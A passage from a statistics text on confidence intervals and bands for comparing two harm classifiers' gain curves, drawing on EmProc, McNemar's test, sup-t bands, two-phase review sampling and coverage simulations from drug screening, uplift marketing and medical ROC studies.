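Adding a harmful output with a high score pushes the lowest-scoring output out of the top 1%. That output is harmful with probability Λ, so the number of harmful outputs flagged rises by 1 − Λ on average instead of 1. Adding a harmless output with a high score also pushes one out, which lowers the number by Λ on average.

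For precision, the same movement of the cut-off makes the binomial interval too narrow. In a week with few high-scored outputs, the cut-off falls and the top 1% includes outputs that are less often harmful. With a precision of 0.5 and a Λ of 0.2, Jiang and Zhao's formula gives a variance 36% higher than the binomial variance.

A team has to estimate Λ, for instance by averaging the verdicts on items with scores close to the cut-off. Jiang and Zhao also describe how to avoid this step by computing the gain separately in several subsamples or by using a bootstrap.

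### The difference between two classifiers

Ash and Hughes-Oliver extend the result to a difference in gain and call their method EmProc, short for empirical process. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_A-\hat G_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat G_A,\hat G_B)$$

where the first two terms are Jiang and Zhao's variances and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat G_A,\hat G_B)=\frac{1}{N\pi}\left[(G_{AB}-G_AG_B)(1-\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B)+\frac{(\gamma-r^2)\Lambda_A\Lambda_B}{\pi}\right]$$

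G_AB is the share of harmful items that both classifiers flag, and γ is the share of all items that both flag. Λ_A and Λ_B are the harm rates at the two cut-offs. The covariance grows as the classifiers flag more of the same harmful items, which makes the estimated difference between them more precise.

They compare EmProc with three simpler methods. IndJZ uses Jiang and Zhao's variances but treats the classifiers as independent. CorrBinom accounts for the shared items but keeps the binomial variances. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired proportions, uses only the harmful items on which the classifiers disagree:

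$$Z=\frac{H_A-H_B}{\sqrt{H_A+H_B}}$$

In the example at depth 0.01, A alone flags 90 harmful outputs and B alone flags 120, so Z is −30/√210, or −2.07. For the same data, with a harm rate of 0.2 at both cut-offs, the four methods give these results:

| Method | Allows for moving cut-offs | Allows for shared items | Standard error of the difference | B's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
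| EmProc | Yes | Yes | 0.0098 | 2.5 |
| IndJZ | Yes | No | 0.0168 | 1.4 |
| CorrBinom | No | Yes | 0.0116 | 2.1 |
| McNemar | No | Yes | 0.0116 | 2.1 |

B's lead of 0.024 is clearly significant under EmProc, borderline under McNemar's test and not significant under IndJZ. EmProc gives a smaller standard error than McNemar's test because it counts each harmful discordant output as 0.8 and each harmless one as 0.2 in the other direction. This reduces the variance of the 30-output lead from 210 to about 210 × 0.64 + 390 × 0.04 = 150.

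### Simulated drug screens

To test the methods, Ash and Hughes-Oliver simulated screens of 150,000 compounds, of which 0.2%, or about 300, were active. They based these figures on a benchmark in which laboratories had tested the inactive compounds too, instead of assuming that untested compounds were inactive. Two algorithms of similar quality scored every compound, and the correlation between their scores was either 0.1 or 0.9. The scores followed normal distributions in one set of simulations and beta distributions in another. They ran each setting 10,000 times, and the number of compounds tested ranged from two to 15,000.

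All four methods kept the rate of false alarms close to the intended 5%. Their power, the chance of detecting a real difference, varied more. With weakly correlated scores, EmProc and IndJZ did about equally well, and CorrBinom and McNemar's test did noticeably worse. With strongly correlated scores, EmProc did best.

Two classifiers trained on similar examples of harm will probably resemble the strongly correlated case, where separate intervals for each classifier waste the most information. EmProc's advantage over McNemar's test depends on the harm rate at the cut-off. If only one item in 100 there is harmful, the two methods give nearly the same results, and McNemar's test doesn't need an estimate of Λ.

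The ordinary versions of the intervals had poor coverage when the algorithms could test only a few compounds. With ten tests in the normal model, the better algorithm found about one active compound on average and the other about 0.4. In many replicates neither found any, so the estimated difference and its standard error were both zero, and the interval contained only zero and missed the small true difference.

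The "plus" adjustment prevents this by adding one to each of the two discordant counts, as if each algorithm had found one more active compound that the other missed. With 300 active compounds and no discordant ones, the plain interval runs from 0 to 0, and the adjusted one from about −0.009 to 0.009. The adjustment raised coverage a lot when few compounds were tested, sometimes above 95%, and made little difference when many were tested.

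Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend using the adjustment for EmProc intervals but not for EmProc tests, because in the normal model the adjustment reduced power when the algorithms tested roughly 30 to 500 compounds. A test may therefore show a significant difference when the adjusted interval includes zero. A team should decide in advance whether to act on the test or the interval.

These simulations are easier than real traffic in one respect, because every compound is independent of the others. If one user sends 50 near-copies of an attack, a classifier will probably flag all of them or none, so the 50 outputs provide little more information than one. All four methods would then give intervals that are too narrow.

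### A protein with 85 active compounds

Ash and Hughes-Oliver then apply the methods to real scores for PPARg, a protein linked to obesity, diabetes and cancer. Surflex-dock and ICM are programs that predict how well a compound fits the protein, and a consensus method takes the higher of their two standardised scores. The collection's 85 active compounds make up 2.65% of the total. The table gives the differences in gain after 32 and 321 tests, which correspond to depths of 0.01 and 0.10:

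| Comparison | Tests | Difference in gain | EmProc standard error | McNemar standard error | IndJZ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus minus ICM | 32 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Surflex-dock minus ICM | 32 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| Consensus minus Surflex-dock | 32 | −0.012 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| Consensus minus ICM | 321 | 0.306 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
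| Surflex-dock minus ICM | 321 | 0.247 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Consensus minus Surflex-dock | 321 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.061 |

With 321 tests, ICM is clearly the worst by every method. The consensus finds five more active compounds than Surflex-dock, but the methods disagree about this lead, with a p-value of 0.02 under EmProc and 0.33 under IndJZ. The consensus uses Surflex-dock's scores, so the two are correlated (0.62), and IndJZ's standard error is more than twice EmProc's.

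With 32 tests, EmProc's standard errors are 23% to 30% below McNemar's, and the leads of the consensus and Surflex-dock over ICM both have p-values below 0.05. But there are nine comparisons, because three pairs of methods are compared at three depths. After a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, no difference at 32 tests is significant, and neither is the consensus's lead over Surflex-dock at 321 tests. With three tests, the methods differ by at most one active compound, which is too little to support any conclusion.

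Even with every label known, 85 positives are too few to tell whether a difference of five is due to chance. The total number of items matters much less, so a team with 100,000 labelled outputs, 85 of them harmful, would face about the same uncertainty.

### Bands for several depths

A pointwise 95% interval is valid at one depth chosen in advance. If a team joins such intervals across many depths into a band, the band contains the entire true curve less than 95% of the time. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) measures this shortfall for a curve of treatment effects over time rather than a gain curve. With a horizon of eight periods, joined 95% intervals contained the whole curve about 63% to 68% of the time.

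A simultaneous band uses a larger multiple of the standard error at every depth. A Bonferroni adjustment for 25 depths allows each interval to miss the true value 0.2% of the time, which raises the multiple from 1.96 to 3.09. The resulting band is wider than necessary for a gain curve, because an estimate that is too high at depth 0.01 is usually also too high at 0.011.

The sup-t band takes these correlations into account. A team can find its multiple by simulation:

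1. Choose a grid of depths and estimate the covariance between the gains at each pair of depths.
2. Convert the covariances to correlations.
3. Draw one random number for each depth from a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and those correlations, and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat, say, 10,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values in place of 1.96.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver's covariance formula also works for one classifier at two depths. G_AB is then the gain at the smaller depth, γ is the smaller depth, and the product of the two depths replaces r². To draw a band around the difference between two classifiers' gain curves, the team needs the covariances between both classifiers' gains at every pair of depths.

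Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, in *Simultaneous confidence bands*, prove that in large samples the sup-t band is narrower than the Bonferroni band, even for nonlinear models. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) adds that the sup-t band's multiple of the standard error grows slowly as the number of points increases, and that the difference in width from Bonferroni is largest when neighbouring estimates are highly correlated. A team can therefore use a fine grid of depths without making the band much wider.

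Ash and Hughes-Oliver tested both bands at 25 depths, again with 10,000 replicates. For a single curve, their plus adjustment adds two harmful items that the classifier found and two that it missed. The adjusted Bonferroni bands had the highest coverage but were the widest. The adjusted sup-t bands were narrower and still had excellent coverage. The results for differences between curves were similar.

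In the PPARg data, the sup-t bands for differences were only slightly wider than the pointwise intervals. The bands show that ICM is worse than both other methods at every depth from 0.02 to 0.5.

### Earlier bands for ROC and precision-recall curves

Machine-learning researchers had already found that bands made by joining pointwise intervals contain far fewer whole curves than they should. In *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves* (2004), Macskassy and Provost trained a decision tree on a large public data set about forest cover. They built 95% bands by several methods and counted how many of 1,000 new test-set curves lay entirely inside each band. The joined bands contained between 0.2% and 43% of the curves.

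On test sets of 12,500 items, two methods from medical statistics did much better. One formed a band by shifting the whole ROC curve up and to the left, and down and to the right, by a distance taken from the bootstrap. This band contained 96% of the curves. The other used Kolmogorov's limit on the largest gap between a sample distribution and the true one, and its band contained 97%. On test sets of 625 items, the bands contained only 47% and 40%, respectively.

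Kolmogorov's limit also gives a simple measure of how much wider a band for the whole gain curve is than a pointwise interval. With fixed cut-offs, the gain curve is a cumulative distribution of the harmful items' scores, so with 1,250 harmful outputs the limit is 1.36/√1,250, or 0.038, at all depths at once. The pointwise interval is widest where the gain is 0.5. It extends 0.028 to either side there, so the band is about 40% wider. At very small depths, the pointwise interval is much narrower and the relative difference is larger, which is a reason to prefer a sup-t band there.

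Rare positives cause further problems. Dugas and Gadoury (2009), in *Pointwise exact bootstrap distributions of ROC curves*, calculated what a bootstrap would give with infinitely many resamples. This removes the random variation between runs, but normal intervals still have zero width when a classifier finds all the positives or none. For their pointwise intervals, they used a plus adjustment to prevent the resulting sharp drop in coverage at the ends of the curve.

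Clémençon and Vayatis (2009), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Precision-Recall Curve*, built confidence bands for precision as a function of recall. They warn that when positives are very rare, a plain bootstrap sample may contain none. They therefore draw positives more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this. They also smooth the scores before resampling, because the ordinary bootstrap approximates the distribution of a cut-off poorly.

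### Choosing a depth after seeing the curve

Suppose a team wants to find at least 80% of harm and picks the smallest depth at which the lower limit of A's gain reaches 0.80. If it uses pointwise intervals, it tends to pick a depth where the data happen to overstate the gain, so the true gain there is below 0.80 more often than the stated error rate allows. The lower limits of a simultaneous band hold at every depth at once, so the guarantee still applies at the chosen depth.

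The same problem arises when a team looks for the depth where B leads A by the most. If two classifiers were equally good and a team compared them on ten independent sets of data, at least one of the ten 95% intervals for the difference would exclude zero about 40% of the time. Results at ten depths on one curve are correlated, so the chance is lower than 40%, but it is still above 5%.

In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examine this for a different curve. A language model answers a question k times, an automatic verifier picks the answer with the highest score, and the curve shows how accuracy depends on k. Readers use such curves to decide how many answers to generate. Sarkar and Baichoo prove that if a band covers the whole curve, the best k is among those whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. This holds however the reader then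 chooses among them.

They also find that covering many values of k at once requires few extra questions. When each question is a new draw from a population, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the largest k, because neighbouring points mostly depend on the same answers. Neighbouring points on a gain curve likewise depend mostly on the same harmful items.

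Guaranteeing a narrow band can still take many answers. For 100 questions and values of k up to 64, 6,400 answers gave an unbiased estimate of every point. To guarantee accuracy within 1/32 at all points, a standard exact design needed 192,000 answers, and Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed about 79,000. Their method covers every question in every round, so it avoids the error from choosing questions at random, just as stratified sampling avoids the error from differences between strata.

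They also tested a bootstrap band with a stated coverage of 95%. It missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly above the expected 5%, while their method missed in none of 3,255 runs. The intervals in *The geometry of AI validation* (2026), which also allow choices after an audit, covered the whole curve in every replay. Such bands are safe for a team that needs a guarantee, but they are wider than 95% coverage requires.

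### The best of many candidates

Teams often compare ten or more candidates, such as different prompts or training runs, and report the highest estimated gain. That estimate is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come first when random error raises its estimate. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) notes that an ordinary 95% interval for the winner no longer has 95% coverage. With ten equally good candidates whose errors are independent, the interval covers the winner's true gain only 78% of the time.

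Candidates scored on the same items share part of their error, which reduces the bias. If ten candidates are equally good and equally similar, the winner's estimated gain is too high by about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference between any two of them. If each pair is as similar as A and B, this bias at depth 0.01 is about 0.01 when reviewers have labelled the whole pool. With the original sample of 1,000 reviews, the bias is about 0.05, which is twice B's lead over A.

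In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that this bias was largest with small samples, noisy data and near-ties. Some corrections based on resampling made the estimate too low. When one candidate was clearly better than the rest, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate. A team should therefore check the gap between the leading candidates before deciding whether to correct.

The simplest remedy is to choose a winner with one review sample and estimate its gain with another. If the budget doesn't allow that, the team can build a sup-t band over all candidates and depths, which is valid whichever candidate it picks. At a single depth, ten independent candidates would raise the multiple of the standard error from 1.96 to 2.8. The band is wide enough to account for the selection bias, but the winner's estimate at its center is still too high. *Flexible Inference for Winners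 with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals for the selected candidates, including the top several.

### Changes for a two-phase sample

None of the four methods accounts for unreviewed items. In a two-phase sample, the estimates of G, G_AB and π have to use weighted counts instead of plain counts, and the estimate of Λ has to be a weighted average of the verdicts near the cut-off. The depth r and the overlap γ need no weights, because every item has both scores.

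The team also has to add the error from choosing which items to review. Let a and b be any two points, each consisting of a classifier and a depth. The second phase adds

$$\sum_j N_j^2\left(1-\frac{n_j}{N_j}\right)\frac{c_j(a,b)}{n_j}$$

to their covariance, where c_j(a,b) is the sample covariance, among the reviewed items of stratum j, between the linearised variables for the two points. These variables use y_i without subtracting Λ, because the pool's cut-offs don't change when reviewers see a different sample. For the traffic target, the team adds this to the EmProc covariance. For the pool target, it uses the second-phase term alone.

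*Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) constructs a band in a similar way for experiments on a fixed population. It estimates the covariance on a grid of points, dividing terms by the probability of receiving each treatment, and then simulates normal vectors with that covariance. For a safety classifier, inclusion probabilities replace the treatment probabilities.

EmProc's extra precision matters only if the review design is good. With the original sample, the second phase contributes a standard error of 0.047 to the estimated difference between A and B. Using EmProc instead of binomial variances reduces the first-phase error from 0.0116 to 0.0098, which barely changes the combined standard error. If reviewers label all 600 discordant outputs, the second-phase error falls to 0.007, and the combined standard error is 0.012 with EmProc and 0.0135 with binomial variances.

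McNemar's test can be badly wrong if a team uses weighted counts in it. In the earlier example at depth 0.10, reviewers saw 400 of 3,000 discordant outputs on each side, and the weighted harmful counts averaged 60 and 90. The test would give the lead of 30 a standard error of √150, or about 12, but the correct value for the traffic target is about 33.

The plus adjustment doesn't carry over directly either, because an added harmful item could represent two or three outputs in the high stratum or 300 in the low one. A similar adjustment lowered coverage in Webber's simulations of sampled legal searches, which is a reason not to use the plus adjustment unchanged.

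The sup-t band needs only the new covariance. In the original sample, the errors in G(0.01) and G(0.10) have a correlation of about 0.89, because both depend so heavily on the one harmful output from the low stratum. For these two depths, the band uses a multiple of about 2.1 standard errors, compared with 2.24 for Bonferroni. But the band doesn't help when reviewers find no harm in the low stratum, because its lower and upper limits at depth 0.10 are still both 1.

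## Simulations in which only a sample is labelled

Other simulations measure the coverage of intervals when only some of the items have labels. The study closest to a safety team's problem is a marketing paper, *We Have It Covered* (Liu and Yuan, 2025). It estimated whole curves for two models from one partly labelled pool, with intervals around each curve and around the difference between them.

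### From extra sales to harmful outputs

The models in this study predict uplift, which is how much a treatment, such as a letter with an offer, raises a person's chance of buying. The uplift curve shows how many extra sales a firm gains by treating the k people with the highest predicted uplift. Nobody can see what the same person would do both with and without the letter, so the firm decides at random who gets one and compares the two groups' averages among the top k:

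$$\hat F(k)=k\,\big(\bar y_{\text{treated}}-\bar y_{\text{untreated}}\big)$$

This comparison is unnecessary when the label is a harmful-or-not verdict, because each output has one verdict and a reviewer can determine it. The bracket becomes the precision, the share of harmful outputs among the top k, and F̂(k) becomes the number of harmful outputs flagged. The precision is also easier to estimate, because the difference between the averages of two random halves of a sample has about four times the variance of a single average over the whole sample.

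Liu and Yuan measured coverage for the quantity in the bracket, which depends only on people above the cut-off. A gain is harder to estimate because it also depends on the total number of harmful outputs, including those the classifier ranked low. Good coverage at a depth of 5% in their study is therefore evidence about precision at that depth, and only indirectly about G(0.05).

### The sampling design

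The firm can't afford to write to everyone, so it collects outcomes in two steps. It first draws a random sample of n_R people from the pool of N. It then adds the n_T people whom model 1 ranks highest among the rest. If k_i is person i's rank under model 1, the inclusion probability is

$$p_i=\begin{cases}1 & k_i\le n_T\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_R}{N}+\Big(1-\dfrac{n_R}{N}\Big)\Pr(J_i\ge k_i-n_T) & n_T<k_i\le n_T+n_R\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_R}{N} & k_i>n_T+n_R\end{cases}$$

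where J_i is the number of people ranked above person i whom the random sample has already taken. Each of them frees a place in the second step, so a person ranked just below n_T may move up into it. J_i follows a hypergeometric distribution.

Suppose the pool holds 200,000 people, and the firm takes 2,000 at random and then 20,000 by rank. Everyone in the top 20,000 is certain to enter the sample. About 202 people near the top will already be in the random sample, so the second step reaches about rank 20,202. Within a few dozen ranks of that point, the inclusion probability falls from almost 1 to 0.01. In effect, the design has two strata, with sampling weights of 1 and 100.

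### The nested bootstrap

Liu and Yuan build their intervals by resampling twice:

1. Draw n people at random with replacement from the n people in the sample, giving everyone an equal chance.
2. From this resample, draw N people with replacement, with chances proportional to their sampling weights. The result is an artificial pool as large as the real one.
3. Rank the artificial pool by each model's scores and calculate both curves and their difference.
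4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, and take the median at each depth.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a hundred times. The middle 95% of the results at each depth is the interval, and their median is the estimate.

The outer draw in step 1 simulates the uncertainty from sampling. The inner draws only turn weights into copies of people, and their median is close to the result of the weighted formula. A team with plain verdicts can therefore skip the inner draws and calculate the weighted gain for each outer resample, which is faster and removes some random noise.

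### Coverage at different depths

Each simulated person had 40 characteristics, five of which affected the outcome. About 20% of people had a positive outcome, and treatment raised the chance of one by 18 percentage points on average. Model 1 was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and model 2 was a logistic regression. Liu and Yuan tried eight sampling designs with pools of 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 people, and ran each combination 200 times. They compared the intervals with the average curve over many simulated pools, so they tested coverage of the traffic target.

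Two of the designs collect 22,000 labels from a pool of 200,000. The top-heavy design takes 20,000 by rank and 2,000 at random, and the random-heavy design does the reverse. The coverage columns give model 1, model 2 and the difference, in that order:

| Depth | Coverage, top-heavy | Standard error of difference, top-heavy | Coverage, random-heavy | Standard error of difference, random-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
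| 5% | 91.5%, 91.5%, 91.5% | 0.086 | 90.5%, 93.5%, 93.5% | 0.030 |
| 10% | 99.5%, 91.0%, 90.0% | 0.056 | 94.5%, 93.0%, 93.0% | 0.021 |
| 20% | 94.0%, 93.5%, 96.0% | 0.040 | 94.5%, 94.5%, 92.0% | 0.015 |
| 50% | 95.5%, 96.5%, 92.0% | 0.017 | 94.5%, 95.5%, 93.5% | 0.006 |
| 80% | 92.0%, 93.0%, 95.0% | 0.006 | 97.0%, 95.0%, 95.5% | 0.002 |

With 200 runs, a coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so any single figure between 92% and 98% is compatible with 95% coverage. Averages over the 19 depths from 5% to 95% are more informative. On average, the intervals for the difference contained the true difference 93.4% of the time in the top-heavy design and 94.4% in the random-heavy one. Part of the small shortfall may come from using only 100 outer resamples. The ends of a 95% interval then lie between the third and fourth most extreme values on each side, which would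 by itself lower coverage to about 93% under the usual interpolation rule. A team can avoid this by drawing 2,000 resamples.

The 99.5% for model 1 at depth 10% is too high to be due to chance, and it stays at 99% or more in the larger pools. In the top-heavy design, the fully labelled group ends at this depth. The likely cause is that step 3 ranks the artificial pool afresh. The sample has about 1,800 low-ranked people with weights of 100, and that number varies by about 40 between outer resamples, so the number of low-ranked people in the artificial pool varies by about 4,000. In some resamples, the top 10% then extends past the fully labelled group and includes a few people with weights of 100. This error affects the real estimate much less, so the interval is too wide. Keeping each output's original flag in every resample avoids the problem.

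### Labels at the top or at random

At depth 5%, the standard error of the difference is almost three times as large in the top-heavy design as in the random-heavy one. To match the random-heavy design, the top-heavy one would need about eight times as many labels. All eight designs show the same pattern in a pool of 200,000:

| Labels by rank | Random labels | Standard error of difference at depth 5% | Coverage of difference at depth 5% |
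|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.286 | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.117 | 93.5% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.089 | 93.0% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.086 | 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.037 | 95.0% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.036 | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.030 | 93.5% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.025 | 95.0% |

With 2,000 random labels, raising the number of ranked labels from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.089 to 0.086. Raising the number of random labels from 2,000 to 10,000 more than halves the standard error.

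This happens because the ranked labels all come from model 1's top choices. The treatment effect in the simulation depends mainly on the square of one characteristic, which a plain logistic regression can't represent, so model 2 probably ranks people very differently. If most of model 2's top 10,000 lie outside model 1's top 20,000, only the random sample can include them, and a 1% sample would contain at most about 100 of them. With 50 of those treated and 50 untreated, the standard error would be roughly 0.09, close to what Liu and Yuan found. Two safety classifiers that share 70% of their top outputs would lose less, but for the same reason.

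Liu and Yuan's scheme also allows several models to choose the ranked labels. After the random draw, the firm splits the rest of the pool at random into one part per model and takes each model's top choices from its own part. With two equal parts, a person whom both models rank highly is almost certain to enter the sample, while a person whom only one model ranks highly has about an even chance. This is a drawback for comparing two safety classifiers, because the outputs on which they disagree matter most but are less likely to be labelled than those both rank highly.

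Ranked labels are still useful to a marketing firm, because it earns money from the people it expects to respond. Liu and Yuan describe the choice as a trade-off between exploiting the model's predictions and exploring the rest of the pool. They add that the random part also helps train the next model, because a model trained only on top-ranked people may work badly on everyone else.

### When the random sample is too small

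The smallest design, with 2,000 ranked and 200 random labels, fails at depth 5%, where its intervals contain the true value only 51% of the time for model 1, 66% for model 2 and 68% for the difference. The problem is gone by depth 15%, where all three figures are between 93% and 96%.

Model 1's top 10,000 people include 2,000 who are certain to be labelled. The random sample includes about eight of the other 8,000, so each of the eight represents 1,000 people. In this simulation, people with the largest uplift nearly always respond when treated and rarely respond when untreated, so eight labels will often show no variation within either the treated or the untreated group. Resampling them then gives almost the same answer every time, just as resampling 300 harmless verdicts does. In pools of 400,000 and 800,000, the same design yields about 16 and 32 such labels, and model 1's coverage rises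 to 71% and 80%.

This happened when one person in five had the outcome. The problem is far worse when harm is as rare as one output in 1,000, which none of the simulations covers. Suppose a pool of 200,000 outputs contains 200 harmful ones, and classifier A ranks 160 of them in its top 10%, so that G(0.10) is 0.80. The top-heavy design would find all 160, but the chance that its random labels include none of the other 40 is 67%. If they include none, every resample would give a gain of 1, and the interval would miss the true gain. The interval would therefore contain the true gain in at most a third of samples, even with 22,000 verdicts. In the random-heavy design, the chance of finding none of the 40 is 1.5%.

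### Two marketing data sets

Liu and Yuan also applied the method to two public data sets. One, released by the advertising company Criteo, has nearly 14 million rows. Liu and Yuan used a random 2 million of them as the pool. About 4.7% of people visited the advertiser's site. They sampled 200,000 people at random and 200,000 by model 1's ranking, and compared XGBoost with a neural network and a logistic regression.

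XGBoost's lead over the neural network was significant only at depth 5%. That is weak evidence, because the intervals are pointwise and there are 19 depths. Liu and Yuan suggest building a simultaneous band from the same resamples when the depth isn't fixed in advance.

The mobile operator MegaFon provided the other data set, which has 600,000 artificial customers, for a competition in 2021. With 60,000 random and 60,000 ranked labels, the neural network was ahead of XGBoost, and the interval for the difference lay at or below zero at every depth. This is much stronger evidence of a real difference. But each application uses a single sample, so neither measures coverage, and both label a fifth of the pool or more, which few safety teams can do.

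### The pool target and the outer resample

Step 1 resamples people who were certain to enter the sample, which suits the traffic target but not the pool target. If the flags stay fixed in the comparison of A and B at depth 0.01, an outer resample of all 1,000 verdicts would give the correct standard error of B's lead for the traffic target, about 14.5. For the pool target, a team should use the rescaled bootstrap.

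Liu and Yuan leave the method's theoretical properties and a finite-population adjustment to future research, and warn that the method may work badly with little data. Saegusa's bootstrap has theoretical support, but its simulations give less evidence about coverage because they compare the bootstrap variance with the variance from the standard formula. In the six data sets with 400 patients, the bootstrap variance was 0% to 8% higher.

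The formula and the bootstrap can give the same variance estimate and both be wrong. In one setting of Saegusa's simulations, the estimate of a treatment's effect on survival had an actual variance of 0.183 across 1,000 data sets. In one of those data sets, the formula and the bootstrap both gave 0.131, which is 28% too low. Measuring how much such errors matter would require counting how often the intervals contain the true value, and the simulations were not designed to do that.

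### ROC curves from partly verified patients

Medical researchers have measured the coverage of confidence intervals in a related problem, estimating a screening test's ROC curve when doctors verify only some patients. They usually summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that intervals for areas corrected for verification bias are computed with the bootstrap.

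Cronin and Vickers tested such intervals on 5,000 simulated patients, of whom 10% were ill. The true area was 0.75, and high-scoring patients were more likely to have their diagnosis verified. They ran 2,000 replications with 2,000 resamples each. When doctors verified 60% of patients, the 95% intervals contained the true area 93% of the time. Coverage fell to 89% with 30% verified and to 77% with 10% verified.

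They then changed which patients the doctors verified. In one version, doctors verified about 3,000 patients, including nearly everyone in the upper 60% of scores and almost no one below, and coverage was only 67%. In another, doctors verified just 500 patients, spread almost evenly over the scores, and coverage was 93%. Including some low-scoring patients mattered more than the number verified, which agrees with Liu and Yuan's comparison of ranked and random labels.

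The estimates also varied widely. When 10% were verified and most of the verdicts were at high scores, the middle 95% of the estimated areas ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. Five samples from the same set of patients gave areas from 0.55 to 0.85.

Computing intervals on the logit scale raises their coverage in moderately small samples. *ssROC* (2023) evaluates algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. With 75 labelled patients, ordinary normal intervals for the area had 89.8% coverage, and logit-scale intervals had 94.9%. For recall at a false positive rate of 10%, the figures were 92.9% and 97.5%. With 500 labelled patients, the coverage of the two kinds of interval differed by at most one percentage point.

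*Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface* (2016) studies tests that sort patients into three classes, in a harder setting where a patient's chance of being verified depends on the disease. Even with about 57% of patients verified, accurate intervals seemed to need at least 500 patients, and preferably more.

### Recall with every flagged item reviewed

Tang and colleagues ran the most extensive test of recall estimates at a single cut-off. They simulated 3,000 patients at a time, with 5%, 10% or 20% ill. In the simulations, doctors reviewed everyone the algorithm flagged and a random 150, 275 or 400 of the others. Across 162 settings, with 2,000 runs each, the 95% intervals contained the true recall 96% of the time on average, and their average width was 0.23. The weighted estimate overstated recall by 0.005, compared with 0.13 for an analysis that ignored the weights.

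The sparsest of these settings resembles the low stratum in the pool of 100,000 outputs. If 150 patients are ill and the algorithm finds 90% of them, it misses 15 among roughly 2,400 unflagged patients. A review of 150 unflagged patients then finds about one missed case on average, and none about 39% of the time. Tang and colleagues use their exact bound when the review finds none. The 96% coverage is an average over all settings, so coverage in the sparsest ones could be lower.

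The small bias is also an average. Webber calculated the bias for a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, including 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant ones. Reviewers check 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 unretrieved ones. The true recall is 0.25, but the estimate averages 0.31 because the sample of unretrieved documents contains only about three relevant ones.

Tang and colleagues also used a pilot sample to decide how to allocate the remaining reviews. This narrowed the intervals by only about 4%, even when the missed cases were concentrated among patients with high risk scores, and coverage stayed at 96%. Departing from random selection had a larger effect. When the odds of review were 1.2 times as high for ill patients as for healthy patients in the same risk group, the estimates of recall became too low and the intervals covered the true value less often.

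## Replays on collections that people have labelled in full

In a simulation, the researcher decides how scores relate to harm. A replay takes that relationship from real data. It needs a collection in which people have already labelled every item, and it works like this:

1. Hide the labels but keep the scores.
2. Draw a sample according to some plan, and reveal only the labels that the plan pays for.
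3. Calculate the estimate and its interval from those labels.
4. Compare them with the answer from the full set of labels.
5. Repeat with new random draws, say, 2,000 times.

With 2,000 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Every repetition samples from the same items, so a replay tests coverage of the pool target and gives no information about the traffic target. It also treats the existing labels as correct, which hides the effect of reviewers' mistakes. Because full labelling is expensive, most of these collections are small, and positives are much more common in them than harm is in ordinary traffic.

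Most replays estimate an average, such as the share of answers that are correct, while a gain is a ratio of two totals. In large samples, advice on choosing a design to estimate an average also applies to gains, provided the linearised variable u replaces the label. Results on coverage are harder to transfer because, in the pool of 100,000 outputs, almost all the variance of G(0.10) comes from the few harmful outputs in the low stratum, and none of these replays has labels that uneven.

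### Score strata and corrections

Liu and colleagues recommend sampling every stratum at the same rate as a starting point, based on replays of four collections. Three record which of two chatbot replies people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, also judged every pair, and their judgments served as the scores. The fourth collection, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. Its human labels record whether the cited evidence supports each answer, and an automatic checker supplies the scores. In the main comparisons, each plan was limited to labels for a quarter of the items.

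They first divided the items into ten bands by score and sampled every band at the same rate. This cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38% on the preference collections, and by as much as 66% on AttributedQA, compared with sampling that ignored the scores. When they shuffled the scores at random, the bands made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information in the scores.

Next they added a correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference, with a coefficient that sets its strength in each band. Even with the best possible coefficients, which they calculated from the hidden labels, the correction cut the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

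The best coefficient reduces a band's variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between scores and labels within that band. A 5% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and a 1% reduction to 0.10. Items in the same band have similar scores, so the scores can't explain much of the variation in their labels.

A real team would have to estimate the coefficients from its sample. When Liu and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for every band, the correction raised the error on the preference collections by 3% to 9%. Without score bands, the same correction cut the error by 5% to 38%, almost exactly as much as the bands do alone. Bands and corrections mostly use the same information, so a team that has already stratified by a score gains little by also using that score for the correction.

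Corrections that use a different model could still help. A language model that rereads each output may notice harm that classifier A's score misses, and a low stratum with 90% of the pool leaves more variation to explain than a band with 10%. But rare harm limits the benefit. In the earlier example, a second model cut the low stratum's variance by only 19%.

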